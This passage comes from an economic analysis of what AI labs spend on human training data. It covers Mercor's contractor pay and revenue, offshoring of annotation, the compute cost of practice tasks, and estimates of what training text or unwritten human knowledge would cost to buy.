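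A high hourly rate can also produce a low income. The woman in ifeng's account took a Mercor job advertised at $45 an hour or more. The project stopped after two days, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the writer expected 20 hours a week for two months and got 10 hours a week for two weeks. Late in 2025, Mercor also ended a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at $21 an hour, and offered them similar work at $16. Mercor says contractors "choose when and how much to work".

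Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on the whole of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models (The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). About two-thirds of revenue goes to the experts who do the work, according to a Chinese account of the same documents by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. A lab therefore pays about $1.50 for every dollar an expert receives, whereas OpenAI paid Sama at least $6 for every dollar that annotators took home, according to *TIME*. Experts can compare offers from several platforms, and they need less supervision and no office.

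Investors expect the business to keep growing. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, twice its value a year earlier. Mercor forecasts that its gross margin will rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. If the forecast is right, the lab will pay about $2.27 for every dollar the experts receive, unless Mercor is earning more from software by then.

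### How much labs spend, and how much they could save

Each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data, according to a 2025 *TIME* investigation cited in Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*. Practice tasks may cost as much again. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these tasks over the following year. Nobody has published what Anthropic actually spent.

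The contractors' revenues make these figures plausible. Surge and Scale together took in almost $2 billion in 2024, and by June 2026 Mercor's revenue alone was running at $2 billion a year. Most of that money comes from a handful of labs.

At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, a $1 billion data bill would be 1.4% of its annual expenses, and a $2 billion bill would be 2.9%. The savings formula used for engineers also applies here. If the bill is $2 billion, two-thirds of it reaches the workers, and the lab moves half of their work to people who earn a quarter as much, the bill falls by 25%, or $500 million. That is 0.7% of Anthropic's expenses. The bill could be larger now, but it would have to exceed $5 billion for the saving to reach 2% of expenses.

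Cheaper data can also be a false economy, because the lab has to spend computing power on whatever it buys. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates the computing cost of a single practice task. A model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

Suppose a programmer needs ten hours to build the task. An American at $120 an hour would cost the lab $1,800, including the contractor's margin, and a programmer abroad at $30 an hour would cost $450. With computing, the totals are $4,200 and $2,850, so the cheaper task is the better buy only if the model learns at least 68% as much from it. Mechanize has a reason to make this argument, because it sells expensive tasks. Also, $15 per million tokens is closer to what customers pay than to a lab's own cost. If the computing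 cost only $600, the threshold would fall to 44%.

### What can move abroad, and what AI is taking over

Image labelling and text sorting moved to poorer countries years ago. Programming tasks can move too, because a computer can check the results and good programmers live all over the world. Some work, such as recording speech in Hindi or Swahili, has to be done abroad. At the cheap end of the market, AITraining.jobs' *Data Annotator* lists a job in December 2026 that pays $6 to $10 an hour and is open to people in most countries.

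Professional work is harder to move offshore. A lawyer in Manila may reason as well as one in New York but has less experience of American courts. Labs also use Mercor to hire former employees of particular companies for their knowledge of how those companies operate, which no foreign substitute would have. Some demand has moved towards rich countries. PYMNTS notes that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States.

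The need for secrecy is another constraint, since contractors can see what a lab is trying to teach its next model. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

AI competes most directly with the lowest-paid workers. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT labelled short texts more accurately than online crowd workers, for less than 0.3 cents a label. A worker paid $2 an hour would have to finish a label every five seconds to match that price, and AI has become much cheaper to use since then.

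Rubrics similarly make experts' time go further. A doctor writes the checklist once, and a model can then use it to grade thousands of answers. The lab buys fewer hours of grading and more hours of rubric writing, the most expensive work. Mercor told investors that it spends three times as much on AI inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

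Each type of expert work may last only until models learn to do it, according to Longreads. That hasn't yet reduced total spending, because labs keep moving on to harder tasks. Anyone budgeting for AGI can't assume that labs will stop doing this before the system matches people at nearly everything, so the hourly rate may keep rising as the work gets harder.

### What if developers had to pay for the text?

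These costs all leave out the largest body of human work in a model, the text it learned from. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of paying people to write that text from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

The estimate uses deliberately low values. The assumed writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost $2.14 and a trillion words cost $2.1 billion. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, with 40 million words, would cost $85,560. Its 15th edition actually cost $32 million, almost 400 times as much.

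Even so, the text cost more than the training for every model in the study, typically by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The factor was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's factor is so high mainly because its training run was cheap. If GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, its text would have cost around $12 billion.

Annotation pay starts at about $1 an hour. Even at that wage, GPT-4's training text would cost nearly 80 times as much as its training run.

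Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay the people who wrote their training text, but they also present arguments against it. A programmer who learns from a blog post and gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share, and a model may be learning in a similar way. American law allows some transformative uses of copyrighted work without permission, and courts are still deciding how far that covers AI training. Compulsory payment could also mean that only the richest companies can afford to build models. For three of the ten developers they examined, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

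The last objection is now weaker for the leading companies because their revenue has grown so much. Twelve billion dollars is about two months of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it is still 16 times what MiniMax spends in a year on everything except staff.

The main problem with this as an estimate of what AGI will cost is that the text already exists. People wrote it for other reasons, and a developer can copy it for almost nothing. A developer who had to pay would also buy less of it. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that a model can be trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality, which could cut the amount to buy by up to three-quarters.

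Actual payments are smaller in total but can be higher per work. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of about half a million books. That is about $3,000 a book, or 20 times the cost of writing a novel under Kandpal and Raffel's method. The settlement was for the piracy, as the judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use.

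### Mahoney's quadrillion dollars

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on text compression, arrived at a far larger sum by pricing knowledge that people have not written down. Mahoney (2025), in *The Future of AI*, recalls that in 2013 he put the cost of automating human labour at $1 quadrillion. Most of it was for collecting a gigabit of knowledge from every person, as fast as people can speak or type. His essay gives no wage or speed, but ordinary values produce the same total:

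Cost = people × (bits per person ÷ bits per second ÷ 3,600) × hourly wage

English text carries about one bit of information per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute, at six characters a word including the space, conveys 15 bits a second. At that rate, dictating a gigabit (a billion bits) would take about 18,500 hours, or nine years of full-time work.

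The world had about 7.2 billion people in 2013. If each of them earned $7.50 an hour for those nine years, the total would be $1 quadrillion. That wage is a reasonable world average, since the world economy produced about $12 per hour worked and roughly 60% of output goes to labour.

| Assumption changed | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | $1 quadrillion |
| People type at 40 words a minute | $3.8 quadrillion |
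| Pay is $2 an hour | $270 trillion |
| Only 1% of each person's knowledge is new | $10 trillion |

The last row matters most. People share a language, common sense and much of their education, so a developer needs to collect this shared knowledge only once. Cyc's staff entered common sense by hand, but language models have since learned most of it from existing text.

They did so with surprisingly little text. GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens contain about 60 trillion bits by the same measure. Mahoney's method would collect that much from 60,000 people, less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's population. If AGI needed a gigabit from everyone, a model trained on so small a fraction of that should have been far less capable than GPT-4 was.

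Mahoney could answer that passing exams is not the same as doing people's jobs. An experienced nurse knows which patients hide their pain, and a mechanic knows the faults of a particular machine, but they may never have written this down. He pointed out in 2025 that three years of chatbots had not yet noticeably affected the job market. The writer willdepue partly agrees in *A Stargate for Data*. He thinks present methods could automate most knowledge work, but that developers are running short of data and should collect it on a vast scale.

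Even if AGI requires knowledge that workers have never written down, collecting it could cost much less than a quadrillion dollars. A new employee doesn't need nine years of dictation to learn a job. Suppose an experienced worker could explain the unwritten part in 200 hours. At $7.50 an hour, interviewing the world's roughly 3 billion workers would cost about $4.5 trillion. Many of them do nearly the same job, and if interviewing one in a hundred were enough, the cost would fall to $45 billion. Developers could reduce it further by recording people at work, or by letting a system ask questions when it gets stuck. They would also have to repeat some interviews as machines, laws and customers change.
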